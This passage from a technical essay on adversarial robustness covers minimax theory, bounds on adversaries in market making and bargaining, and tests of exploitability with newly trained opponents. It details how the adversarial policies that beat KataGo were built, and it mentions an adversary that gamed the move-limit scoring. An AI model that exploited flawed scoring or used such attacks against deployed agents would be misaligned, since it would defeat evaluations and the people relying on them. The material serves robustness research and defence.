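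- The agent's actions that earn at least a given amount against a given reply form a convex set, with no gaps. The same holds for the opponent's actions that keep the agent at or below a given amount.
- If the payoff jumps as a player changes its action, the player can reach the better side of the jump.

The third condition is easy to overlook. In an example from Sion, the agent picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1. The agent earns 0 if x is below ½ and y is 0, or if x is at least ½ and y is 1. Otherwise it earns 1. This game meets the other two conditions, but whoever moves second wins. Randomising removes the advantage of moving second. If the agent chooses 0 or 1 by a coin flip, it earns at least ½ on average, and if the opponent does the same, the agent earns no more than ½ on average.

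*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) covers games in which both players can randomise. The players' strategy sets then only have to be compact and the payoff continuous, without any convexity conditions. This is why randomising closed the gap in the (x − y)² game.

Sion also showed that only one of the two sets has to be compact. A builder could therefore limit the agent's options and leave the opponent's unbounded, but the resulting value may be useless. Suppose the agent chooses x between 0 and 1, the opponent chooses a fee y of any size, and the agent earns x − y. The value is minus infinity whichever side commits first.

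Bargaining often violates continuity. If a seller accepts 80 but refuses 79.99, a buyer that values the item at 100 gains 20 from the first offer and nothing from the second. In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe found a game with jumps like this that has no value, even when the players can randomise. Each player divides a force between two battlefields, and the opponent has an extra half unit on the second. The agent earns 1 if it wins either battlefield, −1 if it loses both, and 0 if it ties one and loses the other. The agent can guarantee itself only ⅓ on average, but no strategy lets the opponent hold it below 3/7.

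Software can quote only finitely many prices, so a value always exists, but it can depend on how finely each side divides its options. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) approximates the battlefield game with finer and finer grids. The agent's value is 0.4 if both players use the same grid, but ⅓ if the opponent can get closer to ½ from below. A buyer that bids in whole cents could face a similar disadvantage against a seller that quotes in tenths of a cent.

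### The largest-number game

Suppose the agent and its opponent each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 1, the other loses 1, and both get 0 if they tie. Abraham Wald described this game in 1945. Neither player can lose more than 1, but there is no upper limit on the numbers they can name.

An agent that always names 1,000 loses to an opponent that names 1,001. Randomising barely helps. If the agent names n with probability 1/2ⁿ, it names 11 or more only once in 1,024 rounds, so an opponent that always names 11 wins over 99.9% of the time. Spreading the probabilities more widely only calls for a larger reply. They have to add up to 1, so for any mix there is some number that the agent almost never reaches. The same argument applies to the opponent, which gives

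$$\sup_{x}\inf_{y}u(x,y)=-1,\qquad \inf_{y}\sup_{x}u(x,y)=1.$$

Here x and y are the players' mixed strategies, and sup and inf are a maximum and minimum that the players might only be able to approach. The gap between the two sides is as large as the payoffs allow.

Worst-case training can't favor one policy over another in this game, because every policy has a worst case of −1. By that measure, "always name 1" is as good as any other policy. Two learners playing the game would keep raising their numbers to beat each other and never finish.

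In *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, Holzman (2023) proved that if a game that ends in a win or a loss has no value, or loses its value when some options are removed, it contains a copy of the largest-number game. A builder can therefore look for places where each side can always outdo the other, such as two buyers that can outbid each other without limit.

If the numbers are capped at N, both players name N and tie, as in Zhang and Sandholm's version of the game. The value is 0 for every cap, but the policy depends on the cap. An agent trained with a cap of 1,000 always names 1,000, so it will lose every round to a counterpart that names 1,001.

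Raising the cap further doesn't solve the unlimited game. Khan and colleagues show that the limit is a tie if both players have the same cap, and otherwise a win for the player with the higher cap. They also prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use a broader kind of randomising, called finitely additive. In the largest-number game, this means giving each number a probability of zero while the whole set has a probability of 1. A program can't draw a number from such a mix, and the equilibrium payoff could be anything from −1 to 1. According to *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011), earlier work found a value with such mixes, but that value depended on the order of averaging, which gave one player an advantage in a symmetrical game.

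### A price that can move without limit

Market makers continuously quote a price at which they will buy an asset and a higher price at which they will sell it. They earn the difference, but lose money if the price moves against their holdings. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) let an adversary choose the drift b, the average amount the price rises in one stage.

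Suppose the market maker holds H units. It expects to buy L₁ units at a distance d₁ below the current price and to sell L₂ units at a distance d₂ above it. Each unit it buys gains d₁ + b, each unit it sells earns d₂ − b, and each unit it already holds gains b. Its expected payoff for one stage is therefore

$$u=L_1(d_1+b)+L_2(d_2-b)+bH=L_1d_1+L_2d_2+b\,(H+L_1-L_2).$$

The first two terms on the right are income from the quotes and don't depend on the drift. The bracket is the net exposure, which is the number of units the market maker expects to hold after trading.

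For example, a market maker that holds 4 units and expects to buy 9 and sell 11 has a net exposure of 2. If both quotes are 0.5 from the current price, it earns 10 from them, and its payoff is 10 + 2b, where b is the price drift. A drift of −100 reduces the payoff to −190, and a drift of −1,000 reduces it to −1,990. If b has no bound, any nonzero exposure makes the worst-case loss unlimited, however good the quotes are. Only policies with zero exposure avoid this, and none exist if the market maker holds more than it could sell in one stage.

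If b has to lie between −5 and 5, the adversary picks −5 and the exposure of 2 loses 10, which wipes out the income. The payoff is linear in b, so the worst drift is always at one end of the range unless the exposure is zero. If the drift can be at most B in either direction, the worst-case payoff is the income minus B times the size of the exposure, so the bound acts as a penalty on each unit of exposure.

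Suppose the market maker could also choose balanced quotes, with zero exposure but an income of only 4.

| Largest drift allowed | Worst case with exposure 2 | Worst case with exposure 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | −10 | 4 |
| No limit | Unlimited loss | 4 |

As with the largest number, the policy depends on the bound the builder sets. The market maker accepts the exposure if the bound is below 3 and avoids it if the bound is above 3.

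Spooner and Savani use Sion's theorem to prove that a one-stage game with bounded drift has an equilibrium. They describe the adversary's choice as depending only on inventory, with the price falling whenever H is positive. But under the payoff formula, the choice also depends on expected trades. A market maker that holds 1 unit but expects to sell 3 more than it buys would lose from a rising price. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, add the effect of each trade on the price. This leaves the payoff's slope in b unchanged, and their existence proofs also need finite limits.

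### Ways to impose a bound

The simplest bound is a box, which gives each quantity its own range. Spooner and Savani kept the drift within ±5 and let two measures of market activity vary by up to 25% either side of standard values. Random price movements in their simulations had a standard deviation of 2 over a full episode, so a constant drift of 5 moved the price by 2.5 standard deviations. A builder with market data can compare a box's limits with past values in the same way.

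A box limits each quantity separately, so it allows combinations that may never occur together. Yang and Xu's adversary controls six quantities. If a builder set each limit at the most harmful 1% of past values, and the quantities were independent, all six would reach their limits together in about one in a trillion cases. The chance is higher in real markets because thin trading and sharp price moves often coincide. Fitting one region to the joint data accounts for these relationships better than six separate ranges, but it takes more data.

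Budgets limit the total harm across an episode. Unlike a box, they work on refusals in bargaining, where a builder can, for example, allow the seller three unprofitable refusals in 20 negotiations. The agent also learns different habits under a budget. Suppose one market maker has exposures of 2, 2, 2 and 2 over four stages and another has 1, 1, 1 and 5. If the drift can be up to 5 in every stage, each loses up to 40. If the adversary instead has a total drift of 10, it uses all of it at the largest exposure, so the first market maker loses 20 and the second loses 50. A budget therefore suits a builder who worries about rare, concentrated shocks.

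When the builder has records of how a counterpart behaves, a divergence ball can keep the adversary close to them. Let σ₀ be the observed probabilities of the counterpart's actions. The adversary may use any σ that satisfies

$$\sum_a\sigma(a)\log\frac{\sigma(a)}{\sigma_0(a)}\le\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. The worst policy in the ball multiplies each observed probability by a factor that grows with the harm that action does. Suppose a seller has refused 20% of offers that would each have gained the buyer 20. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can raise the refusal rate to just under 40%, which lowers the buyer's expected gain from 16 to about 12. The buyer still has something to learn, because the seller can't refuse everything. But the adversary can't take an action with an observed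 probability of zero, so the ball excludes every new tactic. To allow for new tactics, builders can give unseen actions a small probability, or use a measure of distance that also allows prices close to the observed ones.

Loss limits and exit rights bound the outcome instead of the opponent's actions, which makes them the most useful bounds when nobody can list those actions. The buyer's rule of never paying more than 100, for example, works whatever the seller writes. A buying agent could extract the price, quantity and delivery date from each message and reject any contract with other terms. The seller can write an unlimited number of such contracts, but they all lead to no deal, although a seller might still find wording that fools the extraction step.

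These limits can fail when the agent needs them. An order to sell once losses reach 20 won't hold the loss to 20 if the price drops by 30 before anyone buys. They can also remove the training signal. If the drift is unlimited and losses stop at 20, exposures of 1 and 50 have the same worst case, so training doesn't favor the smaller one. A builder can avoid this by also putting a bound on the opponent.

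### Sorting adversaries by the damage they do

A builder can also replace an infinite range of opponents with a few types. Kazari and Dán (2026) do this in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* for teams in which an adversary with unknown aims may take over one member. Their method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by how much damage they do to a fixed reference team trained to do as well as possible without an attack.

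Let V_max be the reference team's expected reward without an attack, V_min its reward under the most damaging attack through a given member, and V(ρ) its reward when adversary ρ controls that member. The adversary's severity is

$$\eta_\rho=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

If V_max is 100 and V_min is 20, an adversary that cuts the reward to 60 has a severity of 0.5. Kazari and Dán divide the scale from 0 to 1 into K equal bands. They use K = 4 in their experiments, so this adversary falls in the second band.

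Training then combines three tasks:

1. In each band, an adversary learns to do as much damage as it can to the current team while its damage to the reference team stays within the band. A penalty rises steeply as it approaches either edge, and if it leaves the band, training pushes it back.
2. A separate network watches the game and estimates whether an adversary is present, which member it controls and which band it belongs to.
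3. The team learns to play well given these estimates, in games with and without an adversary.

The first task differs from ordinary constrained training because the limit and the goal involve different teams. The adversary has to play with both teams, and the program needs two sets of reward estimates.

Kazari and Dán prove that a policy designed for the worst adversary in band k has a regret of at most (k/K)(V_max − V_min) against any adversary in that band. In the example, the limits for the four bands are 20, 40, 60 and 80. With a single band, the limit would be 80 for every adversary, so using four bands doesn't improve the limit for the most severe one. The result assumes that the team sees the full state of the game and uses the policy for the right band.

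They tested BATPAL in a foraging game, a landmark-covering game and two StarCraft battles, with ten adversaries in each. Three of the ten were new to all the teams. One of these minimised the team's reward, and the other two also tried to avoid detection. BATPAL beat all the other robust methods in 11 of the 12 tests against new adversaries. The table shows the share of games won in the smaller StarCraft battle. The last row is a separate benchmark, a team that knows which adversary it faces and has trained against it.

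| Training method | No attack | Reward-minimising | Some stealth | More stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 98% | 72% | 52% | 71% |
| EIR-MAPPO: estimates who is compromised, assumes the worst | 96% | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| Gen-Maxmin: adversary has only partial control | 98% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| RAP: the population method of Vinitsky and colleagues | 94% | 20% | 21% | 74% |
| No robust training | 96% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
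| Known adversary | 100% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

The advantage was smaller across all ten adversaries, where BATPAL had the best score of the robust methods in 29 of 40 tests. BATPAL also won only 66% of games against the mildest band of adversaries in this StarCraft battle, compared with 84% for Gen-Maxmin. This is surprising because the theory's limit is tightest for mild adversaries.

Both the bands and the estimates helped in this battle. The win rate against the reward-minimising adversary was 72% with both, 33% without the estimates, and 42% when Kazari and Dán replaced the bands with four fixed adversaries that made different trade-offs between damage and stealth. The differences were smaller in the landmark game, where the corresponding scores were 0.81, 0.70 and 0.78.

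Sorting opponents by severity is appealing when nobody can list them, because the builder only has to measure their effect on the agent's earnings. But this method needs a loss limit first, because if the drift is unlimited, V_min is minus infinity and the bands have no meaning.

Damage also has to vary by degree. For example, suppose a buyer makes one offer to a seller that will accept 61, 80 or 99, or refuses everything. The reference policy is to offer 61, the best offer to the most cooperative seller. The other three sellers all reject 61, so each has a severity of 1 and they fall in the same band, where the worst seller is again the one that refuses everything. Several rounds of haggling would separate them better, because a hard bargainer might then take away only part of the buyer's gain.

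### Telling whether a bound is too tight or too loose

A bound that is too tight leaves out behaviour the agent will meet. The most direct check is to fit the bound to older data and count how many newer observations fall outside it. If a range covers 99% of last year's prices but only 90% of this quarter's, it is too narrow or out of date. The builder can also freeze the agent and test it against an adversary with slightly wider limits. A market maker with an exposure of 2 declines steadily, losing another 2 for each unit added to the drift limit. If an agent's performance instead collapses just outside the bound, as it does for the agent that always names 1,000, the agent has learned to rely on the limit.

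When the payoff is linear in the adversary's choice, the worst case is at an edge of the adversary's range, however wide that range is. An adversary that always chooses an edge is therefore not evidence that the bound is tight.

One sign of a loose bound is that the agent stops trading, offers 99 to everyone or holds no inventory, and earns much less than an ordinary agent in normal conditions. Another is that its worst-case payoff stays the same during training whatever it does, as happens when a seller can refuse every offer. The builder should also look at what the adversary chose. If no counterpart has ever behaved that way, and a counterpart would lose money by doing so, the bound probably needs tightening or a rationality requirement.

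A bound can limit the opponent by the right amount and still allow the wrong mix of options. Yang and Xu found that adversarial training concentrated on a few unfavourable kinds of market, and that random sampling from the same ranges sometimes prepared the market maker better. They also warn that low exploitability in the training game doesn't guarantee good results in unfamiliar markets.

It helps to train the agent several times with different limits on the opponent and compare the results on two sets of data held out from training, one from ordinary periods and one from bad ones. If a wider limit lowers earnings in ordinary periods without improving results in bad ones, it is only making the agent too cautious. If results in bad periods are still improving at the widest limit tried, the builder should try a wider one.

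## Testing the agent with newly trained opponents

An agent usually finishes training with a good record against the adversaries it practised with, but Littman's soccer experiments showed that such a record is a poor guide to worst-case performance. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) gives a newer example from a card game. Agents that were closely matched when they played each other ended up 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them, although each attack was a single training run.

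A better test uses a new adversary that had no part in the agent's training. This adversary trains against the finished agent, starting from scratch or from an early checkpoint.

### The procedure

A thorough test has five steps:

1. Freeze the agent, with the settings it will have in use.
2. Train several fresh adversaries against it, from different starting points and preferably with different learning algorithms.
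3. Record how much computing each adversary needs to reach a given level of success.
4. Repeat the matches with different amounts of thinking time for the agent, including more than it had while the adversaries were training.
5. Report the agent's worst result.

In a Go program, thinking time is the amount of search before each move. In a buying agent built on a language model, it might be the length of the reasoning before each reply.

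If ten adversaries each play 50 games, the one with the best score owes that score partly to luck, so the builder should test that adversary again in new games before reporting the result.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains very large groups of agents from recorded data, follows much of this procedure. It freezes the agents and trains three adversaries with different initial weights. Two use different policy-gradient methods, and the third picks whichever action has the highest estimated value one step ahead. Each trains for 50,000 episodes, and the paper reports the largest gain any of them achieves, averaged over 1,000 test episodes.

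*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler version of this test on agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. An adversary trains against each frozen agent until the adversary stops improving, and its success rate is the estimate of the agent's exploitability. Agents that had practised only in single-player mode were easier to exploit than almost all those that had trained against other learners. Even so, training agents to resist exploitation was difficult with existing methods for competitive play.

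### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose the builder trains K fresh adversaries, σ̂₁ to σ̂_K. Then

$$v-\min_{k}u(\pi,\hat\sigma_k)\;\le\;v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

The right side is the agent's true exploitability, and the left side is the estimate from the test. None of the K adversaries can do more damage than the worst possible opponent, so apart from sampling error the estimate is never too high, though it may be far too low.

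The test can therefore prove that an agent has a weakness but not that it has none, because an unsuccessful adversary may simply have trained badly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an adversary against Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The adversary's reward dropped to about 0.25 units a round against more advanced versions of Solly. Those versions may have been harder to exploit, or their remaining weaknesses may have been too subtle for the adversary's small network to find. For this reason, the paper treats the figure as a lower bound on how exploitable Solly is.

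Waiting until the adversary stops improving is a limited safeguard, because it may start improving again later. *Mean-Field Diffuser* checks that each adversary's result changed by less than 1% over its last 50 rounds of training. But the adversary that first beat a superhuman Go program made little progress for a few hundred days of computing time, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. Stopping its training when its results levelled off could have missed that strategy.

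Several training runs are more likely to find a weakness than one. If each run has a 30% chance of finding it, three independent runs will all miss it about 34% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 3% of the time. In practice, runs that share an algorithm and a starting point tend to miss the same weaknesses, so the chance that all of them miss one is higher than these figures.

In small games, a computer can calculate an agent's exploitability exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, which avoids the approximation of a learned adversary. Someone building an agent for a larger game could run such a calculation on a miniature version to calibrate the test. If the trained adversary finds only half of the known exploitability there, its failure to exploit the agent in the full game is very weak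 evidence that the agent is robust.

### The attack on KataGo

The best evidence on newly trained opponents comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that tries possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree of continuations. With a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is stronger than any human.

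In 2022 a group of researchers set out to beat KataGo, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how they did it. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could also run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position, though it couldn't see the network's weights. It started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later versions with more search.

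The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing to KataGo and repeated the attack.

The second adversary exposed a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring and capturing all of it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, this cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 95.7% against the patched version. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that training this adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

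If the players swap colours between games, a perfect player is guaranteed at least half the wins. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

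In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses the flaw. Whether a group of stones survives often depends on the empty points it encloses, and there are rules of thumb for telling which of these points really protect it. Those rules can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges the looped ones.

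### Measuring robustness in compute

Tseng and colleagues tried to repair the flaw and, to judge the result, proposed three measures of robustness.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of a successful attack. Write C(σ) for the computing needed to train adversary σ. For a chosen p, the measure is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{C(\sigma):\ \sigma\text{ beats }\pi\text{ in at least a fraction }1-p\text{ of games}\},$$

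where the adversary may use no more computing per move than the agent. With p = 0.5, for example, the adversary has to win half its games. The minimum covers every possible way of training an adversary, so nobody can calculate it for a game like Go. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on it. The agent's own training cost is another upper limit when p = 0.5, because an opponent built by repeating that training should win about half the time.

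Inference-compute robustness is how quickly extra thinking time lets the agent overcome an attack. As a baseline, the builder can match the agent against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search and measure how much extra search the agent needs to gain an advantage. If the agent needs much more extra search to beat an adversary, thinking longer isn't efficiently correcting the mistake the adversary exploits.

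The third measure compares the agent with people, so unlike the other two, it can distinguish a silly mistake from a hard problem. An agent is human-robust if no person of ordinary skill could take over at any point and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result. A buying agent fails this test if a seller talks it into paying 120 for an item worth 100, because any purchasing clerk would have refused.

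### Adding the attack to the training data

KataGo's developers had already tried the most direct defence, training it on the cyclic attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped working. But each time researchers trained the adversary further against a newer version of KataGo, they found another attack.

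| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Second cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second cyclic variant | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
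| May 2024 | Third cyclic variant | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Third cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The 10% in the first row is a later estimate by Tseng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues gave a figure of under 14% for the same attack.

The gift attack came from an adversary trained from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before the original had discovered cyclic play. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why search fixes it more easily than the cyclic flaw.

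In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the second cyclic variant to its training. By May, the cyclic variant's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Those 200 losses make it unlikely that the gift attack's true win rate was above about 1.5%, but they don't limit the win rates of other adversaries. Training an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days produced the third cyclic variant, which won most of its games against the same version of KataGo.

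### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand depends on people noticing each new attack, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the agent first trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general skill. The adversary then trained against the frozen agent.

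The defence worked against the adversaries used in training, but less well against new ones. Each new agent quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained with. The final agent also beat all the earlier adversaries, though it still lost a few games.

| Adversary | Adversary's training compute, as share of agent's | Wins with less search by the agent | Wins with more search by the agent |
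|---|---|---|---|
| Last adversary of the nine rounds | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Fresh, from an early checkpoint | 5% | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Second fresh, from the original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |

The last adversary came from the same line as the earlier ones, but the agent never trained against it. The two new adversaries had no access to the agents from the intermediate rounds. All three still learned cyclic attacks, with differences that people would barely notice. For example, the last adversary favoured a smaller group of stones inside the ring.

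By the strict definition, an adversary that wins 42% of its games doesn't show that the agent is exploitable, since the agent still wins more than half. The result is worrying because the agent loses through a mistake that an amateur who knows about the attack can avoid nearly every time, usually by capturing the small inner group before the ring is in danger. An agent that searches 65,536 positions per move should also be able to avoid it easily.

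The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the agent used 16 visits or more, so a builder who stopped after one of those rounds might have wrongly declared the agent robust. But the ninth adversary could beat the agents from all nine rounds, even when they used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining weak attacks.

An adversary's starting point also had effects that are hard to explain. The ninth adversary trained against an agent using at most 512 visits, yet its attack worked when the agent used 65,536. Both fresh adversaries trained up to the same limit, but their attacks mostly failed at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had expected the second fresh adversary to find a stronger attack, because it started from an adversary that already worked against KataGo with a lot of search. They conclude that the low win rates at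 4,096 visits don't show that the agent is safe at that level of search, and the ninth adversary's results confirm this.

A builder who reports an adversary's compute only as a percentage should say what it is a percentage of. The first fresh adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, including its starting checkpoint. That is 5% of the agent's total of 28,296 GPU-days, which includes 21,681 for the original KataGo. It is about 21% of what the defence added, most of which went to the adversaries the agent trained against. It is also five times the 282 GPU-days used to update the agent itself.

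Finally, the defence made the agent a weaker player. The original KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. This might explain why it misjudged large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board influence each other directly. They estimate that the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

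At 512 visits, this program lost only 2.5% of games to the original cyclic adversary. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause. Self-play may also be a cause, since an agent that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

The attack on the transformer also shows that relative compute is a limited measure of how demanding an attack is. The new adversary's total training compute was 467% of the transformer's, mainly because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The adversary's additional training took about 409 GPU-days, and the rest was inherited from the attack on KataGo.

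In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that alternates between the two designs. They took 24 openings in which a ring had already formed and played each one 30 times against the original cyclic adversary. Their mixed network lost 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% for a convolutional network trained on the same human games.

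This is a real improvement in judging rings, but they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. The pure transformer also did well against the original adversary until the adversary adapted, so we may learn little from the 23.9% about how the mixed network would do against a new one.

### Two readings of the Go results

On an encouraging reading, defending against a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the agent. The attacks also became harder to find. The original adversary won 72% of games at 10 million visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training, whereas the ninth needed 7,337 GPU-days in total to win 42% at 65,536 visits. If this trend continued, attacks might eventually require more compute than they were worth.

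One discouraging interpretation is that each defence covered little beyond the attack it trained on. A person who understands one cyclic attack can handle nearly all of them, but the agent had to learn each variant separately. Attacks also didn't become harder in every respect. After 500 GPU-days, the first new adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo.

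The second reading seems more relevant to an agent whose counterparts keep changing, because an attacker needs only one variant that works and the favourable cost ratio applies to attacks the defender has already seen. But cost still matters if attackers have small budgets. A supplier that can only learn from a few hundred real negotiations a month is in a much weaker position than researchers with a frozen copy of the agent. It could narrow the gap by practising on a public model similar to the buyer's, since the original Go attack transferred between programs.

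These findings describe versions of KataGo released between June 2022 and May 2024, and the program has changed since. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to more hand-made examples. But Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because there are too many corner cases to cover.

KataGo lost a more recent match, in July 2026, but the result doesn't measure its exploitability from an even start, because its opponent began each game with a two-stone advantage. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won by two games to one. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game, Shin avoided complicated fights and held on to the early lead. His win is still impressive, since KataGo had usually beaten professionals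 with the same advantage.

### Possible remedies

Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks with much less compute, so that the agent can train on many more of them. Whether this would be enough depends on how many variants each attack covers. KataGo's developer notes that cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the strength of the inner group and many other respects, and that these differences combine. Each adversary tends to find only one or two flaws, because its training gives little reward for finding more.

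Eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 combinations. An attack in the nine rounds took about 568 GPU-days on average. At that rate, finding one for each combination would take 3.7 million GPU-days, roughly 90 times the total compute used to train the May 2024 KataGo. Attacks that needed less compute would lower the total, but the agent would probably also have to learn more from each one.

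Disturbing the agent's internal signals directly takes less computation than training an adversary to find real moves. But as with embedding-space training, the agent may end up practising against situations that no opponent can create.

Another option is to search for many different situations in which the agent plays badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which does this without training an adversary. A builder would still have to check that an opponent could steer the agent into those situations.

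Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with PSRO or with DeepNash, a method that approximates an equilibrium and has worked in the board game Stratego. They didn't test either in Go. PSRO would still have to find each weakness before the agent could train against it, and the first cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Finally, they propose letting the agent update during use, so that an attacker no longer has a fixed target.

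### Checking what the adversary exploited

An adversary can win often without exposing a weakness in the agent's play. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it had learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit. The program then scored the unfinished board, which could give the adversary a win in a position it would have lost if play had continued. At one point, 59% of games ended this way. Counting them as losses lowered the share to 22%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

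The second newly trained adversary also benefited from a setting. It opens with several passes, and when it plays Black, KataGo could win immediately by passing in reply, but a standard setting prevented this. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary would have found another cyclic attack without this setting, but a builder would want to know that the attack relied on it before retraining the agent. Reading a sample of the games is the simplest way to find such problems.

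An agent can also look robust for the wrong reason. *UC-PSRO* (2026), which trains opposing swarms in a simulator, initially found that agents trained by self-play were about ten times less exploitable than the agents they were compared with. But a fault in the simulator's rewards had led both sets of agents to avoid their mission and play purely defensively. The paper withdrew the result and reported a corrected figure.

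The buying agent could pass a test in the same way by never buying anything, so the builder should report its earnings from ordinary sellers alongside its worst result.

A seller that refuses every offer can't test how well the buyer negotiates, so the newly trained sellers should have to behave rationally. It's worth training some to lower the buyer's payoff and others to raise its regret, because in the coin-collecting game of Lauffer and colleagues, attacks aimed at regret exposed a weakness that attacks aimed at payoff missed.

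## When the counterpart keeps learning after deployment

A fresh adversary trains against an agent that stays fixed. A supplier that retrains its selling agent every month does much the same thing, but more slowly and for its own profit. The developer of the buying agent can keep it fixed or let it learn too, and each choice gives the supplier different ways to exploit it.

### What a frozen worst-case policy keeps

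In a zero-sum game, an exact worst-case policy π* keeps its security value v even against an opponent that learns. Whatever policy σ_t the opponent uses in round t, the agent's expected total over T rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\pi^*,\sigma_t)\Big]\ge Tv.$$

This bound depends on several conditions.

The policy has to be exact, because a learning opponent can keep looking for weaknesses that training missed. The training game also needs the right actions and payoffs. For example, if a design change cuts a component's value from 100 to 90, a buyer that still pays up to 100 can lose 10 on each unit.

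The training game also needs the right actions and payoffs. If a design change cuts a component's value from 100 to 90, a buyer that still pays up to 100 can lose 10 on each unit.

Finally, nothing can carry over from one negotiation to the next. Suppose the manufacturer's production line will stop in December unless it has bought enough components by then. Walking away costs nothing in a single negotiation, so a buyer trained on single negotiations will walk away freely. A seller that learns about the deadline can refuse every offer until December and then ask for far more than 100. To cover this case, the builder has to train the buyer on the whole year as one game.

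Even when all the conditions hold, the policy may earn much less than it could. Consider a short negotiation in which the buyer opens at 61. If the seller accepts, the buyer gains 39 and the seller gains 1. If the seller refuses, the buyer raises its offer to 80 with probability x and walks away otherwise. The seller always accepts 80, which gives each side 20. If the seller refuses the first offer with probability y, the expected gains are

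$$u=39(1-y)+20xy,\qquad s=1+y(20x-1)$$

for the buyer and the seller.

The buyer does worst against a seller that always refuses 61, which leaves the buyer with 20x. Worst-case training therefore sets x to 1, which guarantees the buyer 20. A seller that learns from experience will find that refusing 61 is profitable, so the buyer gets only the guaranteed 20.

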